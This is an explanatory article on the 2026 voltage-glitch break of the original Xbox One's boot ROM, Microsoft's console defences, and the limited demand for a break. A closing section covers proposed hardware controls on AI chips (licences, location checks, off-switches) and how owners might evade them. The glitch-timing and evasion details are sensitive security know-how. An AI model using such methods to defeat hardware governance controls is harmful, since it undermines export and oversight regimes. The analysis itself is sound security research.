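Microsoft could improve the defences whenever it made a new chip, as it did for the One S, One X and Series X. Andrews and Grossman list manufacturing processes that shrank from 28 nanometres in 2013 to 16 and then 7. Much less is known about how well the new defences work.

| Defence | Consoles | Basis for the claim | Public test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls, checkpoints, jails and error correction | 2013 model | Gaasedelen's study of the hardware | Yes, and he got past them |
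| Voltage monitors | Later production, reportedly from 2014 | Accounts of Gaasedelen's talk | None known |
| "Glitch protection" | One X | One line in a Microsoft presentation | None known |
| Separate reset and security processors | One S, One X and Series consoles | The CyberSec Guru | None known |
| Pluton and hardware-held keys | Series X | Microsoft presentations | None known |

Weston's slide on the One X mentions its glitch protection but doesn't explain how it works or how Microsoft tested it. The slide does show that by 2018 Microsoft was willing to present glitch resistance as a feature. A commenter in crtasm's thread is convinced that Microsoft paid specialists to attack its designs. That would be normal for a product like this, but Microsoft hasn't published any results.

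The separate reset processor could help. For example, one processor could check the other's state before letting it continue, so an attacker would need to disturb both. The CyberSec Guru doesn't explain how Microsoft divided the work between the two.

This arrangement may differ from lockstep, in which two processors run the same instructions and a circuit compares their results. In the discussion below mike_hearn's summary, Retr0id reports that Nintendo uses lockstep in the Switch 2, but doesn't know whether Microsoft uses it anywhere. Another commenter suggests running the second processor a few clock ticks behind the first. A single glitch would then hit the two at different points in the program, and their results would probably differ. A third commenter asks whether an attacker could glitch both. That may be possible, but the attacker would have to cause matching faults at two slightly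 different times. Lockstep requires a second processor that does no additional work, although a core as small as the security processor would take up little of a large chip.

Andrews and Grossman identify HSP/Pluton as the Series X's root of trust, the component that all its other security depends on. HSP stands for Hardware Security Processor (Paternoster, 2021, *XBOX SERIES X SoC*). It contains its own small processors, cryptographic circuits, and a feature called SHACK (Secure Hardware Crypto Keys). The name suggests that the keys stay in hardware where software can't read them. If so, an attacker who took control of the security processor might still be able to use them, as on the 2013 model.

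The same slides mention SPLEAP, hardware in the main processor meant to prevent "escalation of privilege" attacks, in which a program gains rights it shouldn't have. It didn't prevent every such attack, because the Collateral Damage exploit, which also targeted the Series consoles, was of that general type. But the slides don't explain what SPLEAP blocks, so the exploit doesn't prove that SPLEAP failed to do what it was designed for.

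None of these features is specifically a defence against glitching, and Andrews and Grossman don't mention one. Their talk at Hot Chips, an industry conference, covered the whole chip, and most of their slides were about graphics and memory. Microsoft may well have kept the voltage monitors without mentioning them, because describing a monitor in detail could help people get around it.

In November 2020 Microsoft announced Pluton as a security processor for Windows PCs, developed with AMD, Intel and Qualcomm, and described the technology as "pioneered in Xbox and Azure Sphere" (Microsoft, 2020). The announcement shows that Microsoft thought the console design worth using elsewhere. But chips that share the Pluton name don't necessarily have the same circuits, so even a thorough test of Pluton in a PC wouldn't show whether the Series X can withstand a glitch.

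## How was the 2013 model broken in 2026?

Markus Gaasedelen began studying the Xbox One's boot ROM in early 2024 and presented a complete break in March 2026 at RE//verse, a security conference. He was known for his work on the first Xbox, but The CyberSec Guru reports that he had never glitched a chip before. He attacked the boot ROM instead of the console's operating systems because, as Pure Xbox quotes him, "if we compromise the boot ROM, we compromise everything."

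Bliss needs two glitches during one boot of the console. One stops the security processor from switching on its memory protection. The other makes the processor run data the attacker put in flash memory. Gaasedelen had to learn what the boot ROM does, and then the timing of each step, to find these glitches.

### Reading a program from silicon

Microsoft ships most of the console's software in updates, so outsiders have at least encrypted copies to study. But the boot ROM never leaves the chip, and anyone who wants to study it before breaking in has to read it from the silicon.

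A ROM of this kind stores each bit as a physical feature that is either present or missing, such as a contact between two layers of the chip. To read the bits, a laboratory usually strips away the layers above, photographs the pattern, and uses software to turn the pictures into ones and zeros. It then has to work out the order the chip reads the bits in, because designers arrange them to suit the wiring.

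The boot ROM holds 64 kilobytes, or about 524,000 bits, so misreading one bit in 10,000 would leave about 50 scattered errors. Microsoft stored error-correcting bits beside the code as a defence against glitches, but they would also help to find these errors, so they may have made the code easier to copy.

Neither The CyberSec Guru nor Semiconductor Engineering explains how or when Gaasedelen got the Xbox One's code, but he must have had it, because he used software imitations of the boot ROM in his research. He also had Chen's 2019 lecture on the console's design, which he refers to extensively in his own talk, according to a commenter in crtasm's thread.

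### Finding out where the processor is

The code shows what the processor will do, but an attacker also needs to know when it does each step. Gaasedelen began by recording how much current the chip drew. Capacitors on the circuit board smooth out small changes in the current, so he removed some of them and powered the chip from a less noisy supply. The recordings then showed recognizable patterns, including the random stalls. He could see when the processor was working and when it was waiting, but not which instruction it had reached.

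He found an opening in the first 1% of the program, where the boot ROM sets up some of the chip's general-purpose pins and then checks the eFuse setting that turns the progress codes off. Torus, who later repeated this part of the research, explains that the pin set-up is visible from outside the chip. A pin picks up electrical noise until the chip takes control of it, then drops to a steady zero. The eFuse check follows almost immediately.

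Gaasedelen glitched the processor at that moment, restarting the console automatically after each try. After hundreds of restarts, the console began sending out its progress codes. This proved that a glitch could make the security processor misbehave. The codes also made later experiments much easier to interpret, because the last one before a crash showed how far the boot ROM had got. The finished attack doesn't need the codes, which is why Torus counts three glitches in the talk while most news reports mention two.

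### Control inside a jail

Gaasedelen next targeted the moment when the boot ROM loads 1SP, the first boot stage in flash memory. 1SP begins with a header, a short block of data that the boot ROM copies onto the chip. An attacker can replace the header, like anything else in flash.

A processor keeps the values it's working on in fast storage slots called registers. The copying routine uses several of them to carry data, saving their old contents to memory first and restoring them when it finishes. If a glitch makes the processor skip the restoring step, the registers still hold pieces of the copied data, and the processor may treat one of those pieces as the address of its next instruction. Gaasedelen compared the routine to a pipe full of water that the attacker controls, which leaks when hit with a hammer.

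To test this, Gaasedelen filled the flash with a recognizable pattern. The console then reported that the processor had tried to fetch instructions from addresses it wasn't allowed to use. One such address, given in Semiconductor Engineering, begins with 5858 and comes from the injected pattern. He could now choose where the processor went next.

That would have been enough on many devices, but the boot ROM copies the header inside one of its memory jails. He could make the processor run fragments of the boot code available there in an order he chose, but he couldn't run his own program.

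### Why the attack needs two glitches

The MPU can't protect anything until the boot ROM has configured it. The boot ROM sets up the 12 reported memory regions one after another in a loop, and a later instruction switches the MPU on. A glitch during the loop can make the processor leave it early and skip that instruction, so the boot ROM continues without any jails.

Timing the glitch was difficult because the console's ordinary start-up signals varied by up to a millisecond relative to the boot ROM. At the speed assumed earlier, 100 million instructions per second, a millisecond is enough for 100,000 instructions, or a third of the program. Gaasedelen found a better signal in the eFuses. The chip reads a few of them just before the boot ROM starts, and each read causes a tiny dip in voltage. He amplified these dips and used them to time the glitch. According to The CyberSec Guru, the remaining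 variation was well under a microsecond.

Microsoft filled the boot ROM with random stalls, but that figure suggests it didn't put a long one between the fuse reads and the MPU set-up, which switches on the jails. If the reported counts are right, an average stall would last about 40 microseconds at the assumed speed, so one there would have made the timing vary far more.

The copying happens later, after many stalls. But the console has to fetch the header from a separate flash chip, and an owner can watch that traffic on the circuit board. Semiconductor Engineering lists flash access among the signals that Gaasedelen used for timing. If he counted from the start of the transfer, the earlier stalls would not have affected his timing.

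The table shows what happens when only one of the glitches works.

| MPU set-up | Copying of the header | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The console starts normally |
| Glitched | Normal | Microsoft's code runs without jails, but the attacker doesn't control it |
| Normal | Glitched | The attacker redirects the processor, but only inside a jail |
| Glitched | Glitched | The attacker's own program runs and can reach all of the security processor's memory |

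The attacker's program starts with only the limited rights of the flash-reading code. But because the MPU is off, it can overwrite the values the processor saved for its privileged mode. When the processor returns to that mode, it loads the altered values and continues under the attacker's control with full rights.

The running hash apparently didn't detect the first of these faults. Perhaps leaving the loop early doesn't change the hash's inputs, or perhaps the next checkpoint comes too late. Once the attacker's program is in control, it can skip the remaining checkpoints.

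Bliss takes over before the boot ROM checks either of 1SP's signatures, so it doesn't matter that Microsoft used two. In crtasm's thread, Retr0id corrected a commenter who had assumed that the glitches hit a key comparison, much as hackers had hit a hash comparison on the Xbox 360. Bliss also avoids the encryption, because the attacker's program is in the header, and the pattern in the addresses shows that the boot ROM copies at least that part of the header unchanged. An attacker who skipped only the signature checks would still have had to encrypt a fake 1SP correctly.

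### How often does it work?

Semiconductor Engineering puts the success rate of each glitch at about 1%. If the two are independent, both work in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of all starts, or one in 10,000. The chance of at least one success in n starts is

1 − 0.9999ⁿ

The waiting time depends on how quickly the attacker can restart the console. None of the cited accounts of the talk gives the restart time, so the table uses two assumed values.

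| Starts (n) | Chance of at least one success | Time at 1 second per start | Time at 0.1 seconds per start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 6% | 10 minutes | 1 minute |
| 1,800 | 16% | 30 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 7,000 | 50% | 2 hours | 12 minutes |
| 18,000 | 83% | 5 hours | 30 minutes |
| 46,000 | 99% | 13 hours | 77 minutes |

According to The CyberSec Guru, the attack succeeded within one to 30 minutes in Gaasedelen's laboratory. This fits a success rate of one in 10,000 if each attempt takes about a tenth of a second. Such a short attempt is plausible because the attacker doesn't have to wait for the dashboard to appear. The boot ROM's 300,000 instructions take only 3 milliseconds at the assumed speed, so resetting the chip would take most of the time. If each attempt took one second, the two reports would conflict unless the glitches worked more often. An average wait of 15 minutes would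 then require one success in 900 attempts, so each glitch would have to work about 3.3% of the time.

The CyberSec Guru expects other people to refine the attack until it takes only a few seconds. If each start takes a tenth of a second, the attack would average five seconds only if one start in 50 succeeded. Each of the two glitches would then have to work about 14% of the time, which is far more often than they do now.

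DonanımHaber's *“Kırılamaz” denilen Xbox One 13 yıl sonra kırıldı*, a Turkish news report, puts the success rate at about one in a million attempts. At that rate, an average wait of 30 minutes would require an attempt every 1.8 milliseconds, which is probably less time than the boot ROM needs to run. The figure may come from confusing the success rate with the number of starts Gaasedelen needed to find the right settings.

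That number was much larger than 10,000. Switching off the MPU changed the timing of everything that followed, so the settings he had found for the copying routine no longer worked. Finding new ones took millions of automatic restarts and wore out several flash chips. Three million restarts, for example, would take three and a half days at a tenth of a second each, or five weeks at one second each.

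In the cost formula, this search belongs to the research cost, R, because others can start from settings that somebody has already found. But Torus noticed that the best moment for the progress-code glitch seemed to change with temperature, so the settings may need some adjustment for each console.

### What did Gaasedelen gain?

In his demonstration, Gaasedelen read out the console's eFuses, displayed Microsoft's copyright notices from the boot ROM, and decrypted the later boot stages. An attacker who can decrypt a boot stage can also alter it and run the altered version, because no remaining check would reject it. The same applies to each later stage, up to the hypervisor and the operating systems, which is why Schneier calls the compromise complete. The altered code still has to be written, and The CyberSec Guru expects a version that ordinary owners could use to need significant additional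 work.

Microsoft's developer mode never allowed full decryption of games, according to Kotaku's *The ‘Unhackable’ Xbox One Has Finally Been Hacked, 12 Years After Release*. Owners had already copied some games in 2024, but each time they had to trick Host OS into opening them. An attacker who controls the boot ROM can get the same data directly, and Microsoft can't prevent this by updating Host OS.

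The attack could also help with repairs. Each Xbox One works only with its own disc drive, so an owner who replaces a broken drive has to move a circuit board from the old one to the new one. Altered software could remove this restriction and revive consoles whose flash memory has failed or become corrupted. Gaasedelen presented repair and preservation as the purpose of his work, and said he had no interest in piracy.

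TechSpot writes that the attack makes private keys accessible. This can only apply to keys inside the console, which don't include Microsoft's signing keys. A game copied using Bliss therefore still needs a modified console or a PC to run.

A successful glitch also does not change the console permanently. The boot ROM's code stays the same and rejects altered software at the next start, so the attacker has to repeat both glitches every time the console is switched on. For everyday use, an owner would need a small device that stays in the console, and a wait of up to half an hour would deter most people.

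### What can Microsoft still do?

The boot ROM's code is correct, but the chip executes it incorrectly when its voltage drops. Microsoft can't rewrite the boot ROM, so the early consoles will stay vulnerable for as long as they work.

Microsoft can still ban an individual console online. According to a commenter in crtasm's thread, a banned console also can't enable developer mode. But Microsoft has to notice the modification, which is hard when the attacker can falsify the first measurement. If the eFuses that Gaasedelen read include the console's individual keys, an attacker might be able to make another machine pose as that console. Microsoft could then ban that identity, and the attacker would have to extract another from a different console.

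Banning every 2013 model from Xbox Live, or no longer issuing new games for it, would be more reliable but would also hurt honest owners. Only a serious outbreak of cheating would justify that, and mike_hearn, in the same thread, expects Bliss to have no commercial effect on game developers or online players.

### Two years of work, with help from AI

The project took Gaasedelen about two years. He was new to glitching, though not to console security, so some of that time must have gone into learning the method. A specialist with his results could probably repeat the work much faster.

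The CyberSec Guru reports that he used AI extensively to write emulators for the boot ROM and the devices it communicates with. An emulator is a program that imitates other hardware on an ordinary computer. In it, a researcher can delete an instruction and watch what the program does next, as many times as necessary, without wearing out a flash chip. Researchers can therefore search for promising targets before trying them on a real console, so they need fewer test machines.

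An emulator can't predict how a real chip will react to a drop in voltage, so Gaasedelen still had to find the right moments through millions of physical restarts. The CyberSec Guru doesn't name the AI tools or estimate how much time they saved. Gaasedelen might have succeeded without them, only later.

### What has happened since March 2026?

Torus's reproduction is the most useful follow-up because it confirms part of the work on a different console with different equipment. Torus started after the talk's recording appeared in March and restored the progress codes. The successful set-up used what Torus calls "suboptimal" components, chosen because they were at hand, which suggests this stage requires patience more than money.

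The glitches on the MPU and the copying routine will be harder to reproduce. Torus checked the result of each attempt by eye on an oscilloscope, and nobody could do that for 10,000 starts. Torus then announced a break and said only that work on the next glitches might continue later. According to the post, other people are attempting the same reproduction. Torus also published the design of a research board that lets the console switch between its original flash memory and a second one, but the board doesn't carry out the attack.

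Coverage of the talk mentions a modchip only as a prospect. TechSpot mentions speculation that developers will build one, and DonanımHaber reports a similar expectation. mike_hearn thinks this is unlikely because somebody would have to make and distribute the chips in breach of the DMCA, an American law against tools that bypass copy protection. The chips would also work only on the oldest consoles. The Xbox 360 had a thriving modchip market despite the same law, so the small number of suitable consoles seems to be his stronger reason.

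Pure Xbox, TechSpot and Kotaku don't quote any response from Microsoft. The company has little to gain from commenting, since it can't offer owners a fix and has no reason to draw attention to the vulnerable model.

### The later consoles

According to Particle.news' *Voltage-Glitch Hack Cracks the Original 2013 Xbox One's Boot ROM* and most other coverage, Bliss works only on the original 2013 hardware. Even consoles of that model would probably resist it if their voltage monitors worked.

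| Console | Bliss | Deepest other break described so far |
|---|---|---|
| Original Xbox One, early production | Works | Collateral Damage in System OS |
| Original Xbox One, later production | Probably blocked by voltage monitors | Collateral Damage in System OS |
| Xbox One S and One X | Not expected to work | Collateral Damage in System OS |
| Xbox Series X and S | Not expected to work | Collateral Damage in System OS |

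For the later consoles, the middle column is based on what Gaasedelen and others know or assume. Nobody has published a serious, failed attempt to hack them. According to mike_hearn, who assumes the Series consoles are harder to attack, Gaasedelen didn't investigate them.

Collateral Damage had already reached the System OS kernel, so Kotaku's description of the One S and One X as "impenetrable (for now)" is too strong. Lander Brandt, who helped write that exploit, argues in crtasm's thread that it wasn't a proper hack of the console because it didn't compromise Host OS. He adds that he and Kirkpatrick hadn't expected anyone to get decrypted games out of it.

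## How much of the record came from weak demand for a break?

The 2013 model had been out for ten years when Gaasedelen started on it, and he broke it in about two years. Few people with his skills may have seriously tried before him, or those who did may have faced a harder job. If the console lasted because few people seriously tried to break it, its record is weak evidence of how well Microsoft's design would protect a chip that many people want to break.

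Before Bliss, a commenter in a December 2024 Hacker News thread mentioned the suggestion that the Xbox attracted less interest from hackers because its owners could already run their own software on it. After Gaasedelen's talk, a user called autoexec wrote in crtasm's thread that Microsoft's best protection was "making something nobody cared enough about to hack in the first place".

### Developer Mode

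Before the Xbox One went on sale, Microsoft promised hobbyists a legal way to run their own software on it, which it delivered in 2016 as Developer Mode. MCV's *ID@Xbox turns three* reports that about three months before launch, the executive Phil Harrison predicted that every retail console would eventually become a development kit. MCV's *Early preview build of Dev Mode out now* reports that Phil Spencer announced Developer Mode at Build, Microsoft's conference for developers. Microsoft's *Dev Mode Activation* (2016), the store page for the app that switches the mode on, gives a release date of 30 March.

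Microsoft's *Xbox Developer Mode activation* explains how to turn on Developer Mode. The owner installs an app that shows a code, registers a developer account, and enters the code on Microsoft's website. The owner can then restart the console in either Developer Mode or retail mode. Developer Mode runs the owner's software but no retail games or apps, and each account can activate it only a limited number of times. Microsoft's *Xbox One Developer Mode Activation Program* allows three consoles at a time for testing and demonstrating apps, and forbids a store that competes with Microsoft's.

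| Date | Price of a developer account | What the owner's software could use |
|---|---|---|
| March 2016 (preview) | $19, once, for an individual | 448 MB of memory, 45% of the graphics processor, 2 to 4 processor cores |
| Autumn 2017 | $19 | For games: 5 GB of memory, the whole graphics processor, 6 cores |
| September 2025 | Free for individuals | No change announced |
| May 2026 | Free for companies too, which had paid $99 | No change announced |

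NDTV's *Now You Can Make Xbox One Games on Your Xbox One* (2016) reports that converting a console was free during the preview, but full access, including submitting apps to the store, required the $19 account. Game Developer is the source for the early limits. It adds that Microsoft planned to raise the memory to 1 GB and that the memory limit didn't apply while a program ran under Microsoft's debugging tool. Microsoft's *More Resources for Universal Windows Platform Games with Fall Xbox One Update* (2017) announced the larger allowance. Microsoft (2025) and Microsoft (2026) announced the end of the fees.

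With 448 MB, a hobbyist had about 5% of the console's 8 GB of memory, which is plenty for an emulator of a 1990s console but not for a large modern game. Ordinary apps didn't get the larger share even after 2017. Microsoft's *System resources for UWP apps and games on Xbox One* still lists a limit of 45% of the graphics processor for these apps, while games get six processor cores, four exclusive and two shared.

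Microsoft could also take access away. According to Input's *Microsoft just secretly killed one of Xbox's best features*, it disabled the accounts of people who had paid the fee but never published anything in its store. Winaero's *Microsoft Store is now free for individual developers* reports that free registration now involves scanning a government ID and taking a selfie. In the same thread as autoexec, a user called mrandish said they had never got round to signing up and hoped that Bliss would lead to something simpler. So Developer Mode probably satisfied many hobbyists, but not all.

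The dates are a bigger problem for the theory. Owners had no Developer Mode for the first 28 months, when the console was newest and interest in it should have been high, and they had only a limited version for another year and a half. Developer Mode can't explain why nobody publicly hacked the console before March 2016, unless hobbyists were content to wait for what Harrison had promised.

### Did Microsoft mean to split hobbyists from pirates?

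The original Xbox showed why a company might want to give hobbyists a legal way to run their own software. Steil (2005), in *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System*, explains that Microsoft used a single security system to keep out Linux, homemade software and copied games. Anyone who wanted to run Linux therefore had to defeat the same protection as a pirate, and once the hobbyists published their method, pirates could use it too. A legal outlet takes away the hobbyists' reason to break the protection.

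It is plausible but less certain that Microsoft intended this, because the evidence is hearsay. A Hacker News commenter remembers a Microsoft developer saying in a talk, which the commenter doesn't identify, that the company meant Developer Mode to deter hacking by giving hobbyists and pirates no reason to cooperate. Neither Chen's abstract nor 3mdeb's notes on his lecture mention Developer Mode. Microsoft describes it on its own pages as a way to build and test apps, and when Spencer announced it, he talked about attracting developers of all sizes.

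Developer Mode could still have reduced demand for a break, even if nobody planned it that way. In *Requirements Framework for Video Game Console Security*, a set of university slides, Tsang argues that console hackers mainly want freedom to use their hardware and software. Tsang cites the Xbox One's Developer Mode as a compromise that may delay a break, but doesn't measure the delay.

Sony's PlayStation 3 is a rough precedent, because early versions let owners install Linux. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion of Bliss is convinced that this greatly delayed the break, both because it kept hobbyists happy and because it gave hackers an obvious place to start, which led them into their long attack on the hypervisor. Developer Mode may have misdirected people similarly. A console in that mode doesn't load the retail keys, so someone who starts there is far from anything a pirate could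 use.

### Games and buyers elsewhere

People who wanted free games could often get them more easily on a PC. NDTV's 2016 report on Developer Mode linked to news that all upcoming Forza racing games, until then exclusive to Xbox, would also come to Windows 10. In *Microsoft's Shannon Loftis On The Xbox One X Future* (2017), Game Informer asked a Microsoft manager whether the company had enough exclusive games to compete. A Hacker News commenter thinks a modified Xbox One would offer little that an ordinary one doesn't, except pirated copies of Halo 5 and a few other games.

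This argument applies more to hackers than to the people who would use their work. Someone who owns an Xbox but no gaming PC would still save about $600 by pirating ten games instead of buying them, even if those games are also on Windows. But that person can't break a boot ROM, and the few people who can are likely to own a good PC, so the console offers them less. One Hacker News commenter says the lack of exclusives has steadily reduced his interest in hacking consoles.

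A single game can also create demand. The old console edition of Minecraft differs slightly from the PC version, and its fans went to considerable trouble in 2024 to get it off the Xbox One. Another commenter would like Microsoft's improved versions of Xbox 360 games, which were made for the newer console and aren't available to PC players.

The Xbox One also sold less well than the PlayStation 4. Pure Xbox's *10 Years Since Its Release, Let's Celebrate The Biggest Turnaround* (2023) attributes this to a much higher launch price and an unpopular plan, later dropped, to require an internet connection and restrict used games. In crtasm's thread, the user joe_mamba puts the Xbox One's market share at about 46% in the United States and 35% worldwide, without giving a source. If those figures cover only the two consoles, Sony sold almost two PlayStation 4s worldwide for every Xbox One.

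Even so, an attack on the Xbox One would have had many potential customers. In the invented example in the first section, fewer than a thousand customers were enough to pay for the research. Lower sales probably mattered because skilled hackers are scarce. A group with time for only one console could reach almost twice as many people by choosing Sony's.

### What people close to the work say

Others say that the hackers did care but failed. One Hacker News commenter says that "the exact same people who thoroughly destroyed the 360" badly wanted to attack the Xbox One but were "outgunned". Another, who claims to have watched events from all sides, says that pirate groups were very interested and that Gaasedelen had been working on the console for years. A third says that graduate students in security had studied it since its release.

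This testimony all comes from people who don't give their names in the discussion. They don't describe a particular failed attempt, so nobody can check how much time went into one or whether it targeted the boot ROM. Pride may also bias both sides. A user called gjsman-1000 suspects that "we didn't care" is an excuse from people who couldn't get in, while admirers of Gaasedelen's work have a reason to make his target sound as hard as possible.

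More concrete evidence of early interest comes from Intel 471's *Cybercrime Exposed Podcast* (2024), which describes a group who, in the early 2010s, stole login details, authentication keys and confidential documents to build their own "Durango", as Microsoft called the Xbox One before its release. They were clearly motivated, but stealing documents from companies requires different skills from attacking a finished chip. The software exploits of 2017, 2019 and 2024 show that some people also kept working on the console after it went on sale, mostly on software layers well above the boot ROM.

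Public records are a poor guide to how much effort hackers made, because people rarely publish their failures and may also hide their successes. Another commenter in crtasm's thread points out that frequent security updates encourage hackers to keep an exploit secret, ideally until the console's commercial life is over, so that the maker can't fix it in time. The twelve years are therefore the time until the first public break, and a private one could have come earlier.

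### Twelve years of how much work?

A simple model shows why the two sides can argue from the same record. Let W be the number of years a skilled person would need to break the console, and let e be the number of such working years that all attackers together put in each year. The expected time until a break is then

W/e

The values in this table are invented, but each pair gives the twelve years that the Xbox One actually lasted.

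| | Work required (W) | Effort per year (e) | Expected time | Expected time with ten people working full time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard target, many attackers | 120 years | 10 | 12 years | 12 years |
| Moderately hard, a few attackers | 24 years | 2 | 12 years | 2.4 years |
| Neglected target | 2 years | 1/6 | 12 years | 10 weeks |

An effort of 1/6 means one person works on the console for two months each year. The date of the break alone isn't enough to tell which row is right, and the last column shows how much the result differs between rows.

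Luck adds to the problem. Suppose that every year of work has the same chance of success. The probability that the console is still unbroken after t years is then

exp(−et/W)

If the expected time to a break is 4 years, about 5% of such consoles would remain unbroken after 12 years, and if it is 234 years, about 5% would be broken within 12. One break after 12 years is therefore compatible with almost any expected time between 4 and 234 years. We can't estimate the ratio of W to e precisely from a single console, let alone W and e separately.

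Bliss is a rare case where the effort is roughly known. It took one person about two years, perhaps not all of it full time, plus an unknown amount of work to read the boot code from the silicon. If W, the work needed for a break, had been two years all along, the twelve-year record would suggest an average of only about two months of skilled work a year, which supports the weak-demand argument.

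But that is hard to reconcile with the testimony about Xbox 360 hackers. If five of them had each spent half their time on the boot ROM for three years, they would have put in 7.5 working years in total. With W at two years, the chance that all of them would fail is about 2%. So either they did much less work than this, or the boot ROM was considerably harder to break at the time.

Hacking the console may well have been harder earlier. Gaasedelen could study the lecture that Microsoft's Chen gave in 2019, and he had AI tools to help him write emulators. Equipment and published methods for glitching had improved over ten years. His two years may also underestimate the time needed, because someone equally capable who gave up after two years wouldn't appear in the record.

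The evidence so far suggests that weak demand explains a good part of the twelve years, but not that the console was easy to break. In crtasm's thread, Retr0id, who knows glitching well, agrees that hackers had little incentive, but thinks the console would have taken a while to break even if they had had more.

### The PlayStation 4

Sony's PlayStation 4 seems a natural comparison because it came out in the same month as the Xbox One, AMD made the main chips of both, and more people bought it. In his 2019 abstract, Chen said that neither console had been cracked to enable piracy or cheating.

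Chen was wrong about the PlayStation 4. Hackers had published exploits for its kernel by 2018, and owners who hadn't updated their consoles were using them to play copied games. In crtasm's thread, joe_mamba also writes that the PlayStation 4 was hacked long before the Xbox One. A commenter on Hacker News describes hacking his PlayStation 4 by opening a help page while the console was connected to a cheap Wi-Fi board, which supplied the exploit instead of the page. Chen's profile on Microsoft's website no longer mentions Sony's console and describes the Xbox One as the only console ever to have such a long record.

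The PlayStation 4 also used a custom AMD chip and was hacked, so such a chip wasn't enough to keep a console of that generation safe. But we can't tell from this comparison whether the Xbox One lasted longer because of its design or because fewer people attacked it. The PlayStation 4 would have attracted more hackers because it had more buyers and no equivalent of Developer Mode, and it also ran different software with different weaknesses.

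The effects of each break are better evidence than the time it took. On the PlayStation 4, control of the kernel was enough to play copied games. The Collateral Damage exploit gave Xbox owners control of the System OS kernel in 2024, but they still couldn't play copied games. They needed a second flaw just to copy a game, and there is no documented case of such a copy running on an unmodified console. Weak demand may have delayed the attack on System OS, but it can't explain why a successful attack achieved so little. The hypervisor and the separate operating systems limited what attackers could do with the kernel.

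### What happens when someone offers a prize

Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small, cheap computers, deliberately encouraged people to attack one of its chips. In August 2024 it released the RP2350, a microcontroller with strong protection for its price, and offered a prize for breaking it. About a year later, *Security through Transparency*, by Muench, Cullen and colleagues, presented five different attacks on the chip.

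The RP2350 has several of the Xbox One's defences against glitches. It inserts random delays, counts the steps of its start-up code to detect skipped ones, and repeats important calculations. It also has glitch detectors, which early Xbox Ones lacked or didn't use. For the challenge, attackers had to extract a 128-bit secret from the one-time programmable memory of a locked chip with secure boot switched on.

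| Attack | What the attacker does | Fixed in later versions of the chip? |
|---|---|---|
| Power-up attack | Disturbs the circuit that reads the one-time memory as the chip starts | Yes |
| Forced "vector boot" | Glitches the voltage so that the chip restarts into unsigned code | Yes |
| Laser attack | Causes a fault with a laser | Yes |
| Double fault | Corrupts the same instruction twice so that the secret stays unlocked | Yes |
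| Ion-beam attack | Uses laboratory instruments to read the memory directly | No |

Two of the attacks show how a glitch detector can fail. In the forced restart, the attacker loads a program into memory and sends an ordinary USB command to restart the chip from it. The chip should block the restart, but a voltage glitch at the right instruction lets it go through. Raspberry Pi had calibrated the detectors for the chip's usual clock of 150 megahertz, but the code that handles USB commands runs on a slower clock. Muench and colleagues tested different glitches until some got past the detectors.

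The double fault uses electromagnetic pulses instead of the power supply. As the chip prepares to accept USB commands, it calculates which parts of the one-time memory to lock. A fault can shift the result so that the locking circuit ignores it. The chip does the calculation twice and compares the results, so the attacker has to cause the same error both times. The detectors measure voltage only at certain places on the chip, so a pulse aimed elsewhere may not reach them.

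The challenge doesn't show how long the Xbox One would have lasted with a prize for breaking it. Raspberry Pi gave attackers documentation that Gaasedelen never had for the Xbox, and anyone could buy the chip cheaply, configure it and replace it when it broke. The prize and the openness both helped, but one challenge isn't enough to separate their effects. The RP2350 is also a much simpler product, so its W may be far lower.

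But the challenge is relevant to the later Xbox models, because nobody is known to have publicly tested their voltage monitors. The RP2350's detectors would also have a clean record if nobody had tried to get past them. When several capable teams tried, the detectors made the attacks harder but did not prevent them. Four of the five attacks led to repairs, which Raspberry Pi could make only in newly manufactured chips.

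Nintendo's Switch 2 may be a better test of the weak-demand theory, because it has popular games that aren't available on PC and hackers have usually been quick to attack Nintendo's consoles. Its security processor also uses lockstep to detect glitches. In crtasm's thread, gjsman-1000 predicts that the console will still be unbroken in 2035. If it is, weak demand would be an unlikely explanation. A quick break would be weaker evidence about the Xbox One, because the attackers might have exploited a mistake that only Nintendo or its chip supplier made.

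## Which of these protections would work on AI chips?

An AI chip that enforces usage rules has the same basic problem as the Xbox One, because the person it restricts can open the case. But while Microsoft decides which programs a console may run, most proposals for AI chips let the owner choose the programs and instead restrict who may use the chip, where, or for how much computing.

### What the proposals want a chip to do

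US export controls limit which countries can buy the most advanced AI chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in *Secure, Governable Chips* (CNAS, 2024) that such controls must be broad to work, which hurts American companies, and that smugglers already get around them. It suggested enforcing some policies on the chips themselves, so that a government could change a rule through a software update backed by secure hardware.

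RAND, a research institute, examined two mechanisms of this kind in 2024. One was a licence that the chip needs to work. The other, the "fixed set", would let a chip exchange data at high speed only with certain other chips, so that buyers couldn't build a supercomputer from chips meant for smaller jobs. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) surveys a wider range of mechanisms, including reports of how much computing a training run used. It also points out that honest owners could use location reports to prove that their chips hadn't gone to a banned buyer.

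| Rule | How the chip would enforce it | What an owner might try |
|---|---|---|
| Valid licence | Stops or slows down without one | Reuse an old licence, or install firmware that doesn't check |
| Location | Answers a timed challenge with its own key | Extract the key and answer from somewhere else |
| Reporting of use | Signs a record of the computing it has done | Alter the record or withhold it |
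| Cluster limit | Refuses fast connections to unapproved chips | Connect the chips through an ordinary network |

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes the licence in detail. A regulator signs a licence for a chip, and the chip disables itself when the licence runs out, even without an internet connection. Manufacturers could deliver a minimal version as a firmware update, possibly within a year, if the chips can verify their firmware, reject older firmware, and store data where the owner can't change it.

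Suppose a licence allows one chip 1,000 hours of work. The chip must accept only signed firmware, or the owner could install firmware that lacks the licence check. It also needs anti-rollback, or the owner could install a genuine version from before the check existed. Finally, it must prevent the owner from restoring an old copy of the hour counter, or the 1,000 hours would never run out. Microsoft faced these problems with the Xbox. According to the same proposal, public documentation suggests that Nvidia's H100, an accelerator from 2022, already has all three protections, but it would still be open to physical attacks.

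*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), a follow-up, proposes making those attacks harder by building thousands of small security blocks into a chip, each of which checks for a current licence, so that no single block is worth attacking. If an attacker had to cause a separate fault in each of 1,000 blocks, and each fault independently had a 1% chance of working, the chance of success in one attempt would be 0.01 to the power of 1,000, which is effectively zero. But the faults may not be independent. A dip in voltage can spread across a chip and disturb many identical blocks in the same way, so only tests on real silicon could show how much the repetition helps. The repetition doesn't help if someone steals the key that signs the licences.

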